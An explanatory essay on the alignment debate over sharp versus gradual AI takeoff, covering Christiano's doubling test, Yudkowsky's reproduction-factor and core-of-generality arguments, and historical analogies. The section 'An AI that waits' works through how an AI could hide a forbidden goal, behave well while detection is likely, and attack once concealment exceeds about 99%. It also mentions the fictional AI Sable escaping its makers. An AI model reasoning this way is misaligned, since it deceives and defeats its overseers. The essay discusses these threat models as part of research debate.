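# Why alignment researchers who expect a sharp threshold and those who expect gradual change read the same evidence differently

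## The two views and the record of their debate

AI alignment is the problem of making an artificial intelligence system pursue the goals its developers intend, including in situations it did not encounter in training. People who work on it have argued since at least 2008 about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level usefulness to far beyond it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, expect AI to pass a single dangerous threshold after which lessons from earlier systems no longer help. Others, including Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, and Buck Shlegeris of the safety organisation Redwood Research, expect a series of intermediate systems that people can learn from. The founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work, also expect this but are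 much more optimistic about the outcome.

The two groups share most of their data. They read the same papers, argue under one another's posts and, except for Mechanize, fear much the same thing, an AI that turns on the people who made it. Even so, a new result can push them in opposite directions. Suppose a system learns to avoid the actions that its operators flag as bad. A gradualist can see this as training working as intended. Yudkowsky raised the same case in a written debate held in a chat channel (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021) and put it on his main path to disaster. In his view, the system has begun to work out what its operators notice, while they congratulate themselves on how good it is.

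### What each side believes

On the sharp-threshold view, AI development passes through one short, decisive period after which people can no longer correct a misaligned system. Proponents call the first run of a system able to defeat human control the "first critical try." Nobody could repair an alignment failure at that point, so developers' methods must work on that try, although they could test them only on weaker systems.

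Expecting a sharp threshold is compatible with expecting technology to improve smoothly. Yudkowsky said in 2021 that one can always find some step in the process that is continuous. He expects an AI that can hide 95% of the meaning of its actions to appear before one that can hide its actions completely, perhaps only two hours before. The weaker system does nothing conspicuous, to avoid alerting its operators, and the stronger one attacks, so a small increase in ability completely changes the system's behavior. He also believes in a core of generality, a compact set of cognitive abilities that, once found, extends to nearly every domain, much as brains selected for chipping handaxes could also do nuclear engineering.

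Gradualists claim that dangerous capability will arrive through many intermediate systems, each weaker than the next and each a chance to learn. Both sides agree that there will be precursors, meaning earlier, weaker systems that do part of what a later system does. Gradualists expect people to buy these precursors and rely on them for long enough to find out how they fail and do something about it. In 2021, Christiano gave the example of programming, where he foresaw "crappy coding assistants, and then slightly less crappy coding assistants", which would speed up coding a great deal before anything drastic happened.

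"Slow takeoff", the older name for what gradualists expect, is misleading because the change they describe would still be fast. Christiano told Yudkowsky that once AI made the whole field of AI research twice as fast, the next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. Tom Davidson, who modelled takeoff from trends in computing power, estimated about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them, with clearly superhuman systems within a further year. In Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander compared this to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had earlier used the terms differently. According to AI Impacts, a slow takeoff in his book *Superintelligence* lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years,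 and a fast one minutes to days, so most of what Christiano calls slow is moderate in Bostrom's terms.

People who expect gradual change can still consider AI dangerous. Christiano has said that he predicts relatively continuous growth in the performance of AI systems, but that he is not claiming AI is safe, or even that the risk will emerge gradually. In his Astral Codex Ten review of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, Alexander wrote that incrementalists like himself usually put the odds of catastrophe at 5, 15 or 30 percent, and guessed that MIRI's figure was somewhere around 95 to 99. He had worked on *AI 2027*, a scenario with no sudden threshold, in which an AI becomes misaligned step by step during internal testing, reaches the public for ordinary commercial reasons and receives control of the economy a piece at a time.

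People also hold both views with varying degrees of confidence. Christiano once put about 30% on a fast takeoff by his own definition, and 10 to 20% on the stranger kind of world that Yudkowsky imagines. According to a reader's notes, Issawiki's *Late 2021 MIRI conversations*, Yudkowsky conceded to Richard Ngo, a researcher who had recently joined OpenAI, that no single principle rules out about five years in which the economy booms and the world does not end. Yudkowsky thought that several separate things would have to surprise him for that to happen.

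### Christiano's doubling test

In his February 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds", Christiano proposed what became the dispute's standard measure. By his definition, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, world output now doubles about every 25 years, which is about 2.8% growth a year. Doubling in four years requires about 19% annual growth, and doubling in one year requires 100%.

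He reasoned that people can build a worse version of a thing before they can build the good one, and that a slightly worse version of an extremely powerful AI would already change the world almost as much. He thought the historical record fit this pattern, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. He also concluded, counterintuitively, that AI has large effects sooner in a slow takeoff, because the world is already in upheaval by the time the most powerful systems appear.

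Yudkowsky worked through the essay live on 14 September 2021 and accepted very little of it. Christiano had described the other camp as expecting annual growth to jump from 3% to 3,000% without stopping at 30%. Yudkowsky replied that he thought it most likely that growth would stay at about 5% until everyone abruptly died, with no year of 3,000% growth. If an AI that consumes the solar system within days counts as the first one-year doubling of output, he was happy to argue that no four-year doubling would come before it. He also thought the word "sooner" was unfair because it implies a fixed arrival date for superintelligence, when the two camps disagree about that date too. He said the slow curve should start to rise a little before the fast one peaks, and should peak later.

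A takeoff can pass the test without feeling slow. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* offers a simple model in which AI can replace human labour perfectly, so total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. If human output is fixed at 1, the first one-year doubling begins when AI output also reaches 1, because the total then grows from 2 to 4. Four years earlier, AI output was 1/81 and the total was about 1.01, so the economy very nearly doubled over those four years. A little ordinary growth in human output would cover the shortfall, so the economy just passes the test. But yearly growth over the four years and the doubling year that follows is roughly 2%, 7%, 20%, 50% and 100%. Someone living through the first two of those years might notice nothing odd in the statistics.

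In the same model, if AI output grew tenfold a year, the first one-year doubling would begin when AI produced an eighth as much as humans did. The economy would have grown only about 12% in the previous four years, so the takeoff would count as fast. Under these assumptions, whether a takeoff counts as fast depends only on whether AI output more than roughly triples each year.

The test has two weaknesses as evidence. It cannot distinguish the two views until very late, because both camps expect growth of a few percent a year for now, and Yudkowsky expects that to continue until everyone is dead. It also measures economic output, which the sharp-threshold side does not much care about. Yudkowsky expects regulation and slow adoption to keep output on trend, whatever the laboratories can do. He described one way Christiano could win, in which a crude AI persuades voters in rich countries to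 open their borders and allow house-building, and world output doubles in four years. He added that everyone would still die. A four-year doubling would therefore prove his economic forecast wrong but, by his own account, would not change his conclusion about alignment. Similarly, gradualists could be wrong about the economics and still be right that people had years to study weaker systems, if those systems stayed inside laboratories.

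### The record, 2008 to 2026

In 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated on the blog Overcoming Bias whether one AI project could suddenly pull ahead of the rest of the world. Hanson expected specialised systems to improve gradually across the economy. In his 2021 debate with Christiano, Yudkowsky argued that the Go program AlphaGo and the language model GPT-3 had since refuted Hanson, but he admitted that events had also been more extreme than he had predicted.

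The fullest record is the *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, a set of chat logs from autumn 2021 that MIRI published almost unedited. The participants include Yudkowsky, Soares, Christiano and Ngo, as well as Rohin Shah of DeepMind, Ajeya Cotra of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and Carl Shulman of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The dates and subjects below follow MIRI's index.

| Dates (2021) | Main speakers | Subject |
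|---|---|---|
| 5–12 Sept | Ngo, Yudkowsky | How hard alignment is; "pivotal acts", meaning actions that stop any later AI from destroying the world |
| 14 Sept | Ngo, Yudkowsky | Whether Yudkowsky's abstractions about intelligence predict anything; how governments will respond |
| 14–15 Sept | Yudkowsky, Christiano | "Takeoff Speeds", then a live debate |
| 18–20 Sept | Soares, Yudkowsky, the investor Jaan Tallinn | How an AI might behave well until it is strong enough not to |
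| 20–21 Sept | Christiano, Cotra, Yudkowsky | What each model predicts; computing power against new designs |
| 21–22 Sept | Shulman, Yudkowsky | Extrapolating trends; AI's economic effects |
| 22–24 Sept | Christiano, Cotra, Yudkowsky | Whether early prototypes have little impact; concrete predictions |
| 23 Sept–2 Oct | Open group discussion | How to forecast technology in general |
| 25 Sept | Ngo, with replies from Yudkowsky and others | Narrow AI in science; US–China coordination |
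| 4 Oct | Ngo, Yudkowsky | Shallow cognition against deep generality |
| 19 Oct–27 Nov | Christiano, Yudkowsky | Near-term predictions; the evolution of human intelligence |
| 6–14 Nov | Shah, Yudkowsky | Why alignment may carry over to new situations less readily than capability does |

The record includes two essays as well as the logs. On 19 October, Yudkowsky attacked the "biological anchors" method, which Cotra had used to estimate when general AI would arrive. Holden Karnofsky defended it on 23 December, partly by arguing that she meant it as a soft upper bound on the date. According to MIRI's *February 2022 Newsletter* (2022), the last transcripts came out on 28 February 2022.

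The tone darkened that spring. On 1 April, under cover of an April Fool's joke, Yudkowsky announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity", since humanity was not going to solve alignment or even try very hard. Later that year he published "AGI Ruin", a list of his reasons for expecting catastrophe, and Christiano wrote a reply. The "Sharp Left Turn" essay appeared the same year. In 2025 Alexander was still directing readers to it for an explanation of why MIRI expects one AI to go from harmless to frightening before anyone notices, though he wrote that he had argued with MIRI about this and did not really understand their reasons himself.

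Yudkowsky and Soares make their case to the general public in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published on 16 September 2025. They call for an international treaty to halt AI progress, backed by controls on computer chips, and tell the story of Sable, a fictional AI that escapes its makers. Several reviewers who share some of their worries objected to the same part of the argument. Alexander noticed that Sable depends on an invented "parallel scaling" technique, which turns a story about many competing AIs improving over years into one about a single AI that flips from safe to dangerous. He wrote that if Yudkowsky and Soares think such a technique is likely, that is their real disagreement with everyone else, and they should have spent more time defending it. Clara Collier's review in Asterisk magazine, *More Was Possible*, traced the book's basic story to blog posts and papers written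 mostly between 2005 and 2008. Later, in the comments on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, she withdrew her claim that the argument needs "FOOM", the field's slang for runaway self-improvement, but kept a weaker claim that it needs a pretty radical discontinuity between the first general AI and the systems before it.

In *I enjoyed most of IABIED* (Buck 2025), Shlegeris recommended *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to lay readers. He was quite sympathetic to a qualified version of its title, that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence with techniques like today's, but objected that the book slides from this to the unqualified version. The philosopher William MacAskill objected instead to the book's confidence. In an exchange reproduced in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a defender of the book said that one can hardly be more than 90% sure that a race to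 superintelligence ends well. MacAskill replied that a 10% chance of ruin was neither what the book argued for nor what he had argued against.

Mechanize's founders, whose views were further from the book's, argued in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), dated 25 November, that the book's theory makes no testable predictions about existing systems. Ten days later the legal magazine Lawfare published Jakub Kraus's review, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), which treated the matter as open. The Mechanize essay was posted to the Effective Altruism Forum on 27 January 2026. One reply from the other camp was that people may well get a little better at aligning weak models each year, but that this does not help with the one critical try.

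### Why the same result can move people apart

A likelihood ratio is how probable an observation is on one view divided by how probable it is on the other. Suppose someone wakes to a wet street and wonders whether it rained overnight or the street-cleaning lorry came past. Either would wet the street, so the ratio is about 1 and the wet street favours neither explanation. Then she sees wet roofs. If rain wets the roofs 95 times in 100, and a night with only the lorry leaves them wet 5 times in 100 because of dew, the ratio is 19. Her odds on rain rise nineteenfold, whatever they were before, so odds of 1 to 4 would become 19 to 4.

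The same arithmetic can score forecasters against each other. Epistemic credit is the weight a forecaster gains or loses when a stated prediction resolves. It can be measured in bits, and gaining one bit doubles a forecaster's weight relative to a rival. If one forecaster gives rain an 80% chance and another gives it 40%, the first gains exactly one bit if it rains. If it stays dry, she loses about 1.6 bits, because she gave dry weather 20% and her rival gave it 60%. A forecaster who states no probabilities can't gain or lose credit, which causes friction in this debate.

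Two people who agree on an observation's likelihood ratio always update in the same direction, however far apart they start, because each multiplies their odds by the same number. So when an observation moves Yudkowsky one way and Christiano the other, they must disagree about what each view predicts, and another observation of the same sort will not settle that disagreement. A milder version of it concerns the friendliness of present-day chatbots. Barnett and colleagues count this heavily against the sharp-threshold view, while Yudkowsky and Soares put the ratio near 1 because companies train chatbots to sound friendly whatever lies underneath. Trends in time horizon (the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that a model completes with a given success rate) would also do little to favor either view if both camps expected them.

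Much of the disagreement about what to predict comes from the choice of reference class, the set of past cases a forecaster uses to predict a new one. A family estimating how long their new kitchen will take could look at their neighbours' kitchens or at their builder's past jobs, and the two records may give different answers without showing which one to use. *Hyperbolic takeoff* says the central difficulty with general AI is that the reference class is empty, since nobody has seen such a system, though its author thinks other information can be pieced together in its place. Christiano looks to ordinary technologies. Yudkowsky looks to humans and chimpanzees, and complained that "Takeoff Speeds" treats competitive manufacturing as the natural comparison without arguing for it.

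A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's mind about the larger dispute. Suppose a couple disagrees about moving to the country, but she would agree to go if her employer let her work from home, and he would give up the idea if it didn't. They can settle the dispute by asking the employer. The participants in the 2021 discussions had trouble finding a question like that. In remarks that opened the closing discussion of the *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, Ngo thought that differing attitudes to high-level abstractions had hindered the argument, as they had in the Hanson debate. He doubted that more debate would help, and suggested trying to understand Yudkowsky's worldview well enough to rederive its conclusions, in the hope of finding clearer cruxes.

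While moderating between Ngo and Yudkowsky, Soares asked them two questions, according to Issawiki. The first was whether an AI whose thinking is not yet "scary" could end the period of acute danger. Yudkowsky thought only a very powerful system could, while Ngo seemed to think a weaker one might. The second was whether people will have a longish period to study such pre-scary AI before the dangerous kind arrives. Ngo thought this was likely, and Yudkowsky said it would surprise him.

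## Why one side expects a jump and the other expects precursors

Whether people will have enough time to study weaker systems depends on how improvements in AI turn into effects on the world. Yudkowsky accepts Christiano's premise that a slightly worse AI will come before an extremely powerful one. But in their September 2021 debate about "Takeoff Speeds", he rejected the conclusion that the slightly worse AI would change the world almost as much, because he thinks an AI can be very close to its successor in design and still change almost nothing.

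### From technology to cognition to impact

Yudkowsky describes a chain in which technology (algorithms, chips, training data) produces cognition, meaning what a system can work out, and cognition produces impact on the world. Smooth progress in technology leads to smooth impact only if both links are smooth, and he doubts that either is.

A precursor with 19 of a later system's 20 critical insights doesn't necessarily have 95% of its intelligence. Yudkowsky asked Christiano to think of an AI system that only starts working after somebody tells its builders about batch normalisation, a technique that stabilises neural network training. Christiano agreed that this happens to individual projects all the time, but he did not think it happened to the best system in a field, because its builders have already made the easy improvements.

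An AI system can also be capable without having much impact. A week later, in a discussion with Christiano and Cotra, Yudkowsky said GPT-3 had few uses because it was not quite right and not quite complete. He compared it to a self-driving car that handles 99% of road situations and is almost worthless economically. Christiano thought GPT-3 was still really dumb, and that this mattered far more than the gaps in its coverage.

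Yudkowsky asked for an example of a company that had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and now has 10% of Amazon's market value, and of a cryptocurrency that came out a year before Bitcoin with all but one of its ideas and handled 10% as many transactions. These examples are a weak guide to AI, because online shopping and digital money both favour a few big winners, so a rival with nearly the same technology can still fail. But they are enough to show that having nearly the same ideas doesn't always bring proportionate success, which is all Yudkowsky was trying to show. He warned readers not to treat any one of his scenarios as essential to his view.

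### The core of generality

Yudkowsky expects cognition to jump because he believes in a core of generality. A small number of genetic changes gave humans a huge range of abilities that chimpanzees lack, so he infers that a small design change can open up many domains at once, and that AI researchers could find one. In 2021, he saw GPT-3 as covering many subjects without much depth in any, because gradient descent, which trains neural networks by nudging their parameters to reduce errors, had memorised enormous numbers of surface patterns. He did not think the most direct way of enlarging GPT-3 would give it a deep core.

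Christiano did not feel that GPT-3 was missing a core. He expected later models to "gracefully glide up" to human-level intelligence, mostly through added layers and tweaks.

Christiano and Yudkowsky tried to turn this disagreement into a prediction about future designs. Christiano named possible changes, and Yudkowsky rated each one as large or small. He rated so many as large that, by Christiano's count, large changes were already arriving more than once a year. Yudkowsky answered that large changes are easy to find, but ones that work are much rarer. Christiano then suggested asking whether new designs make models scale radically better or keep them on the existing trend, perhaps with 10 or 100 times less computing power.

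Yudkowsky's view depends on the assumption that the step from chimpanzees to humans was not mostly a matter of raw brain size. When Cotra asked what would change if it had been, he said that would be a pretty different world and would affect his views on takeoff. Intelligence would be less scary, he said, if evolution had simply made brains bigger and intelligence had increased predictably as a result.

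### Self-improvement above a critical value

Christiano wrote that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is very good at it. Yudkowsky replied with an example from nuclear physics. In a pile of uranium, a neutron can split an atom, which releases more neutrons. The reproduction factor is the average number of next-generation neutrons that each neutron produces. He pointed out that the pile's output behaves very differently when this factor is 0.999 than when it is 1.001.

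Suppose a pile starts with one neutron and runs for 10,000 generations. With a multiplication factor of 0.999, the expected number of neutrons at the end is 0.999 to the power of 10,000, or about 0.00005. With a factor of 1.001, it is about 22,000. Raising the factor by a fifth of one percent makes the expected number nearly 500 million times larger.

In the AI version, a generation is one round of improvement, in which the gains from the last round help the system find new ones. Below 1, each gain leads to smaller gains and progress fades unless people keep working on the system, while above 1 the gains grow from round to round without that help. Yudkowsky thinks AI could pass from one to the other very quickly. Humans took about 10,000 years to go from being mediocre at improving their own mental tools to being barely able to build AI, a short time by evolution's standards. He put the equivalent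 gap for AI at about a month, or possibly an hour.

One commenter thought a nuclear reactor was a poor comparison for a self-improving AI. In a reactor, the neutrons multiply and the uranium sets the multiplication factor, whereas the AI's ability would both grow and set the factor. That could make the growth more violent, since the factor would rise as the AI improved, but it also means the reactor can't be used to estimate how long the rise would take.

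The timing also depends on how long each round lasts. The table shows how long a thousandfold increase would take if the factor stayed fixed and each round took a month.

| Reproduction factor | Rounds needed | Time at one round a month |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | Never gets there | Never |
| 1.001 | About 6,900 | About 576 years |
| 1.01 | About 690 | About 58 years |
| 1.1 | About 72 | About 6 years |
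| 2 | 10 | 10 months |

A system just above the critical value would improve slowly, so a sudden takeoff also needs very short rounds, or a discovery that raises the factor from below 1 to well above 1 in one step. Yudkowsky has reasons to expect both. He thinks that once researchers have a working artificial mind, they can make it 100 times larger by adding 100 times as many chips, and that it could run some thoughts 10,000 times as fast as a person.

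### An AI that waits

In Yudkowsky's third mechanism, an AI holds back until it can hide its actions completely. This requires no jump in ability. Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at 1 and detection at −99, because its operators would shut it down or retrain it. With a 95% chance of escaping notice, its expected gain from acting is 0.95 minus 4.95, or −4, so it behaves well. At 99% it breaks even. At 99.5% its expected gain is 0.5, so it attacks. Its operators see good behaviour followed by an attack, although the AI has become only slightly better at hiding.

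People can face a similar step. Yudkowsky imagined a laboratory whose AI can design tiny factories, but not yet ones good enough to stop other people from building dangerous AI. A demonstration would attract unwelcome attention without stopping them, so the operators also wait, and the public does not see the precursor.

This mechanism assumes that the AI already has a goal its operators would forbid, and that it can judge its chances of success well. An AI that overrated its chances would act too soon, and its operators could learn from the failed attempt. Christiano can accept much of this without expecting a fast takeoff. He told Yudkowsky that the basic reason alignment is frightening is almost unrelated to takeoff speed, though a fast takeoff would make advance preparation more useful.

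### Christiano's crowded field

Christiano expects a valuable capability to attract many competent people and a lot of funding, and he expects those people to find the large, easy improvements early. After that, he expects progress to come from many modest improvements, with giant jumps becoming rare. When he and Yudkowsky resumed the argument in November 2021, he explained that these were claims about what is typical and that exceptions were possible.

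His rule of thumb is to be surprised when research produces something worth far more than it cost. A tenfold return would not surprise him in a case picked because it went well. He would be surprised if a company spent $1 billion and then earned $100 billion a year, and even more surprised if someone spent $100 million and took over the world. He attributes AlphaGo's jump to computer Go moving from individual programmers to a large laboratory. In 2021 he guessed that the world spent about $10 billion a year on AI research and $100 billion on hardware research. He expected the total to be in the trillions by the time AI was close to transforming the world, which would leave few large gains for anyone to find.

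In "Takeoff Speeds", Paul Christiano argued that if someone can raise the money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier someone could have raised half as much to train one that could transform it, and made enormous profits for six months. Yudkowsky thought this assumed that none of the thresholds he had described existed. On his view, the AI from six months earlier would not achieve 95% of a takeoff. He also thought that any AI able to transform the world quickly, despite bureaucratic resistance, would already be dangerous enough to get out of control if its makers had failed to align it.

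Christiano applies the same reasoning to self-improvement. If a system could take off in a day, he expects that a system years earlier could and would have taken off in a month. He thinks it makes sense to ask how long any AI would need to take off, and he guesses that this time falls smoothly, perhaps by half each year. At that rate, going from a month to a day takes about five years. Going from two years to two hours takes about thirteen, so the two-year system would have finished its takeoff about eleven years before the two-hour system existed.

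Yudkowsky agreed that a system able to take off on its own in two years would come before one able to do so in two hours, but he disagreed that it would clearly come more than two years before. Cotra suggested describing the difference by time to takeoff, which is infinite for present systems because they would never take off on their own. Yudkowsky expects it to drop from infinity to a fairly small number, while Christiano expects it to drop to a fairly large number and then keep falling. Christiano said this was probably the main disagreement. In terms of the reproduction factor, Yudkowsky expects researchers to go from below 1 almost straight to 2, and Christiano expects them to spend years at 1.01 and 1.1.

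### When AI overtakes human researchers

Christiano expects AI to overtake human researchers when the two are about equally productive. He asked Yudkowsky why AI would overtake people only once it could double its ability in ten seconds, when it could already do so with a doubling time of a year. If human researchers add one unit of progress a year, and AI adds 0.125 units in the first year and doubles its contribution annually, AI matches them three years later.

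| Year | Human research | AI research | Total | Growth on the year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.125 | 1.125 | |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 11% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 20% |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 33% |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 50% |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 67% |
| 6 | 1 | 8 | 9 | 80% |

The total bends upwards around year 3 because the AI's contribution, which is still doubling as it did before, is now big enough to dominate it. Anyone watching the field would have seen AI do 11%, 20% and 33% of the research in the three years before it reached 50%.

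The table leaves out the effect of faster research on AI itself. Christiano expects the doublings to shorten once AI takes over most of the work. If the first took six months and each later one took half as long as the last, they would all fit into a year. Most of the time for learning from weaker systems would therefore come before AI took over the research. Christiano thinks people would get more warning than that, because humans and AI working together will probably outperform AI alone, so the speed-up would start earlier.

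Yudkowsky doubted that the columns meant anything. Christiano asked him whether one can measure how fast researchers improve AI. Yudkowsky answered "obviously not" and asked what would go on the vertical axis. Christiano suggested measuring how quickly the computing power needed for a fixed task falls and how quickly quality rises for a fixed budget. Yudkowsky thought these would be interesting but not obviously relevant to anything important. If an AI with 95% of the necessary parts contributes nothing to research, its column could stay at zero for years and then jump to 8.

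### Undiscovered secrets

The day after the September debate, Yudkowsky added that "Takeoff Speeds" assumes a world without secrets. He took the term from the investor Peter Thiel, who uses it for things that can be discovered but are not yet widely known. Without secrets, many powerful groups know which path leads to general AI and how much money it will make, and they invest in it as early as possible. Nobody could then spend $1 billion on computing power for that path before anyone else had spent $100 million.

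Yudkowsky has written fiction set in a world like that, where mRNA vaccine factories would have been ready before Covid-19 because someone had calculated that they would be profitable. He thinks that on Earth, technology very often advances in areas with too few investors to guarantee that their efforts overlap. Even if the world spent a trillion dollars on what looks like AI research, the dangerous prototype could still come from a strange project outside the mainstream. One company can also keep an advantage in a crowded industry, as he said the chipmaker TSMC did at the time.

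A commenter replied that gradualists only have to rule out a single secret big enough to produce both 30% annual growth and Dyson spheres, hypothetical structures that capture a star's energy. Different groups could still discover many secrets worth about $1 billion each, which together would produce accelerating growth. The question would then be how lumpy progress is. This fits what Christiano says elsewhere. He found it quite plausible that ten competent people could build something significantly better than Google Translate, and he expects such surprises to become milder as the stakes rise.

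Christiano's view depends on the path to world-changing AI running through mainstream research rather than a neglected area. When Yudkowsky asked him about this in November, he replied that "something like that is definitely a load-bearing assumption". He added that the path need not be the most profitable way of doing anything, but he expects it to have far more work behind it than language models had in 2021.

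Yudkowsky explained how investors could miss the jump. He supposes that general intelligence produces a substance called G, and that a creature needs a large amount of G before it can beat specialists at their own tasks. A prehistoric investor who wanted fast runners would have funded better cheetahs and ignored humans, who outran cheetahs only when they built cars. Companies that want profitable robots may likewise ignore the research that leads to general AI.

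Christiano accepted the comparison but thought it left out what mattered most. He expects general AI to help people design robots, and above all to help them design AI, long before it makes a better robot. He expects this AI to be "mediocre before it is great", and thinks the mediocre version would be spectacularly valuable. He wanted to know whether AI that can replace human designers arrives an hour before the AI that takes over the world, or two years before. To Yudkowsky, AI that could replace human designers sounded like a sign that the world was about to end or had already ended.

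Spending on AI can partly test the two views. In the second September discussion, Yudkowsky said that if a single project to build general AI cost more than about $50 billion, observers should begin to lean slightly towards Christiano's view. He thought that spending of $10 trillion might be about 20 times as likely on Christiano's view as on his own. But heavy spending wouldn't settle the matter, because Yudkowsky's view also allows for it. When Karnofsky, Cotra's colleague at Open Philanthropy, later asked him about a team with $1 million to $10 million a year overtaking laboratories with over $1 billion, Yudkowsky said this remained possible but was not his main expectation, since many of the interesting recent results had come from people using huge amounts of computing power.

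### How both views fit a smooth decade

Christiano asked Yudkowsky whether he would be surprised if, in ten years, AI was a pretty big deal but there was no "crazy AGI" (artificial general intelligence). Yudkowsky answered that this would be "mildly but not too surprising". He would suppose people had built many neat things in areas where an AI can get far by playing against itself or learning from huge datasets. He mentioned self-driving cars, a much better version of OpenAI's coding model Codex, and a $100 billion AI companion industry.

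All three of his mechanisms allow for such a decade. Below the critical value, people drive progress, so it follows their effort. An AI that expects its operators to catch it misbehaving behaves well, and a core that nobody has found does not affect any graphs. Even its discovery might look minor. Yudkowsky told Karnofsky about a scenario he was drafting, in which Google Brain publishes what looks like a 20% improvement. Another laboratory then adapts the technique, and its AI becomes able to keep learning as it runs. He compared this to adding a "gear" that starts things moving, perhaps slowly enough at first that people still have to push. He contrasted it with turning up a dial by 50%, so that everything happens 50% faster.

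Christiano expects a decade of smooth progress, but he can also explain some jumps. He expects them in areas with few researchers and little money, and he explained EfficientZero, a surprising Atari result, this way. He also thinks a hard takeoff would be very likely if people were unwilling or unable to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day became willing.

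A smooth decade would still be some evidence for the gradualist view. If a gradualist had given it a 90% chance and Yudkowsky had given it 60%, the likelihood ratio would be 1.5, or a little over half a bit in the gradualist's favor. But "mildly" is not a probability, so nobody can work out how much credit Yudkowsky should lose. In a comment on the debate, he described his story as "business as usual until the world starts to end sharply" and said that both he and Christiano tend to predict the near future by extending straight lines.

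Christiano had hoped for an earlier sign. He thought that anyone who expects the world to end out of nowhere should also expect products that earn $100 billion a year to appear out of nowhere. Yudkowsky did not expect this, because he thought regulation and general sluggishness would hold such products back. Christiano concluded that this ruled out many of the easiest ways to test the two views, since earnings were the only general measure they had of whether an advance was a big deal.

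## Historical precedents that both sides cite

Yudkowsky suggested in November 2021 that he and Christiano argue about past events instead, because they had so few forecasts to compare. He said that past events are concrete and that people can often look up facts about them that neither man already knew. Christiano agreed, though he thought this would take the discussion away from AI.

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about some of the facts, but more often about whether a case resembles AI. Christiano gives most weight to technologies that many people were already paying to improve, such as semiconductors, cars, solar panels and genome sequencing. Yudkowsky gives most weight to inventions that achieved little until they first worked, such as aeroplanes and nuclear reactors. Both ways of choosing cases are reasonable, but Christiano's mostly yields examples of gradual progress and Yudkowsky's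 mostly yields jumps.

### Humans and chimpanzees

Humans and chimpanzees have similar brains, but only humans build nuclear plants. Yudkowsky's belief in a core of generality rests largely on this contrast, since natural selection had time to add only a few genes after the two lines split. He thinks the contrast shows that there is a similar change for AI researchers to find, but it doesn't show that they will find it early.

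In "Takeoff Speeds", Christiano replied that chimpanzees are nearly useless because evolution wasn't trying to make them useful. A quality that nobody is trying to improve can change abruptly. A phone's weight may jump from model to model while its camera, which the makers are working on, gets steadily better. AI developers do want useful systems, so he expects usefulness to rise more smoothly. When Yudkowsky and Christiano debated the essay, Yudkowsky accepted that this could somewhat change how smoothly usefulness rises. But he thought chimpanzees are useless because they lack generality. He argued that building a nuclear plant involves so many unfamiliar subjects that evolution could not have trained an animal for each one separately.

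In a later discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano guessed that humans differ from chimpanzees mainly in having more neurons. He pointed out that chimpanzees are already exceptionally clever animals, and that brains had been growing faster and faster in both primates and birds. To him, this suggested that the important step came long before humans, who are the result of a long buildup.

Yudkowsky answered by pointing to elephants, whose brains weigh three to four times as much as ours. He argued that if intelligence came just from having more brain, large animals should have become intelligent first, because extra brain tissue uses a smaller share of their energy. He thinks human ancestors had better algorithms, so they gained more from each added synapse (a connection between neurons). Cotra objected that elephants have fewer synapses than humans. Christiano said elephants' brains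 are large mostly because they have large bodies to run, and he thought elephants might well have become intelligent within 100 million years if primates had not done so first.

Cotra noticed that Yudkowsky had argued for a major improvement in algorithms between dinosaurs and humans, but not between chimpanzees and humans. Yudkowsky conceded that his model did not require the later improvement in the same way, though he still expected that brain circuitry had changed in many ways during that time. The concession matters because he had already agreed that intelligence would be less alarming if the step from chimpanzees to humans came mostly from bigger brains. In that case, AI researchers could expect to see the equivalent of chimpanzees, and then of slightly cleverer chimpanzees, as they made their models bigger.

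Christiano also estimated the gap by extending the relationship between brain size and intelligence among people down to a brain the size of a chimpanzee's. The result was about four standard deviations below the human average, or an IQ of 40, and he did not think chimpanzees were obviously much duller than that. Yudkowsky called the comparison "pretty blatantly false". He suspected that most people with an IQ of 40 have damaged brains rather than small healthy ones, so they don't show what a smaller brain can do.

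Genetics could help to settle this. Yudkowsky suggested dating the mutations in brain-related genes, and said he would put a lot more priority on finding such research if it could change many people's minds. His view would gain support if many mutations that affect something other than size spread while human brains were growing, and Christiano's would if few did. Yudkowsky also said that if models like GPT-3 stopped improving with size and needed a new architecture, he would count that as evidence that humans differ from chimpanzees in kind. But when he and Ngo discussed GPT-3's shallow memorising of patterns, he granted that it was some evidence for a view close to Christiano's.

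Christiano also conceded that one species taking everything looks more like Yudkowsky's picture of AI than his own. But he did not think they could learn much about companies from it, because people can pool money and staff in large coalitions, and he expects large coalitions to beat small ones.

### The first nuclear pile and the Wright Flyer

Scientists built the first self-sustaining nuclear reactor at the University of Chicago. Yudkowsky agrees that an almost-critical pile preceded it by about an hour. Other earlier nuclear systems produced little net power, because a chain reaction dies out below the critical point. The Wright brothers also built prototypes before the Flyer, but these were not simply slower aeroplanes.

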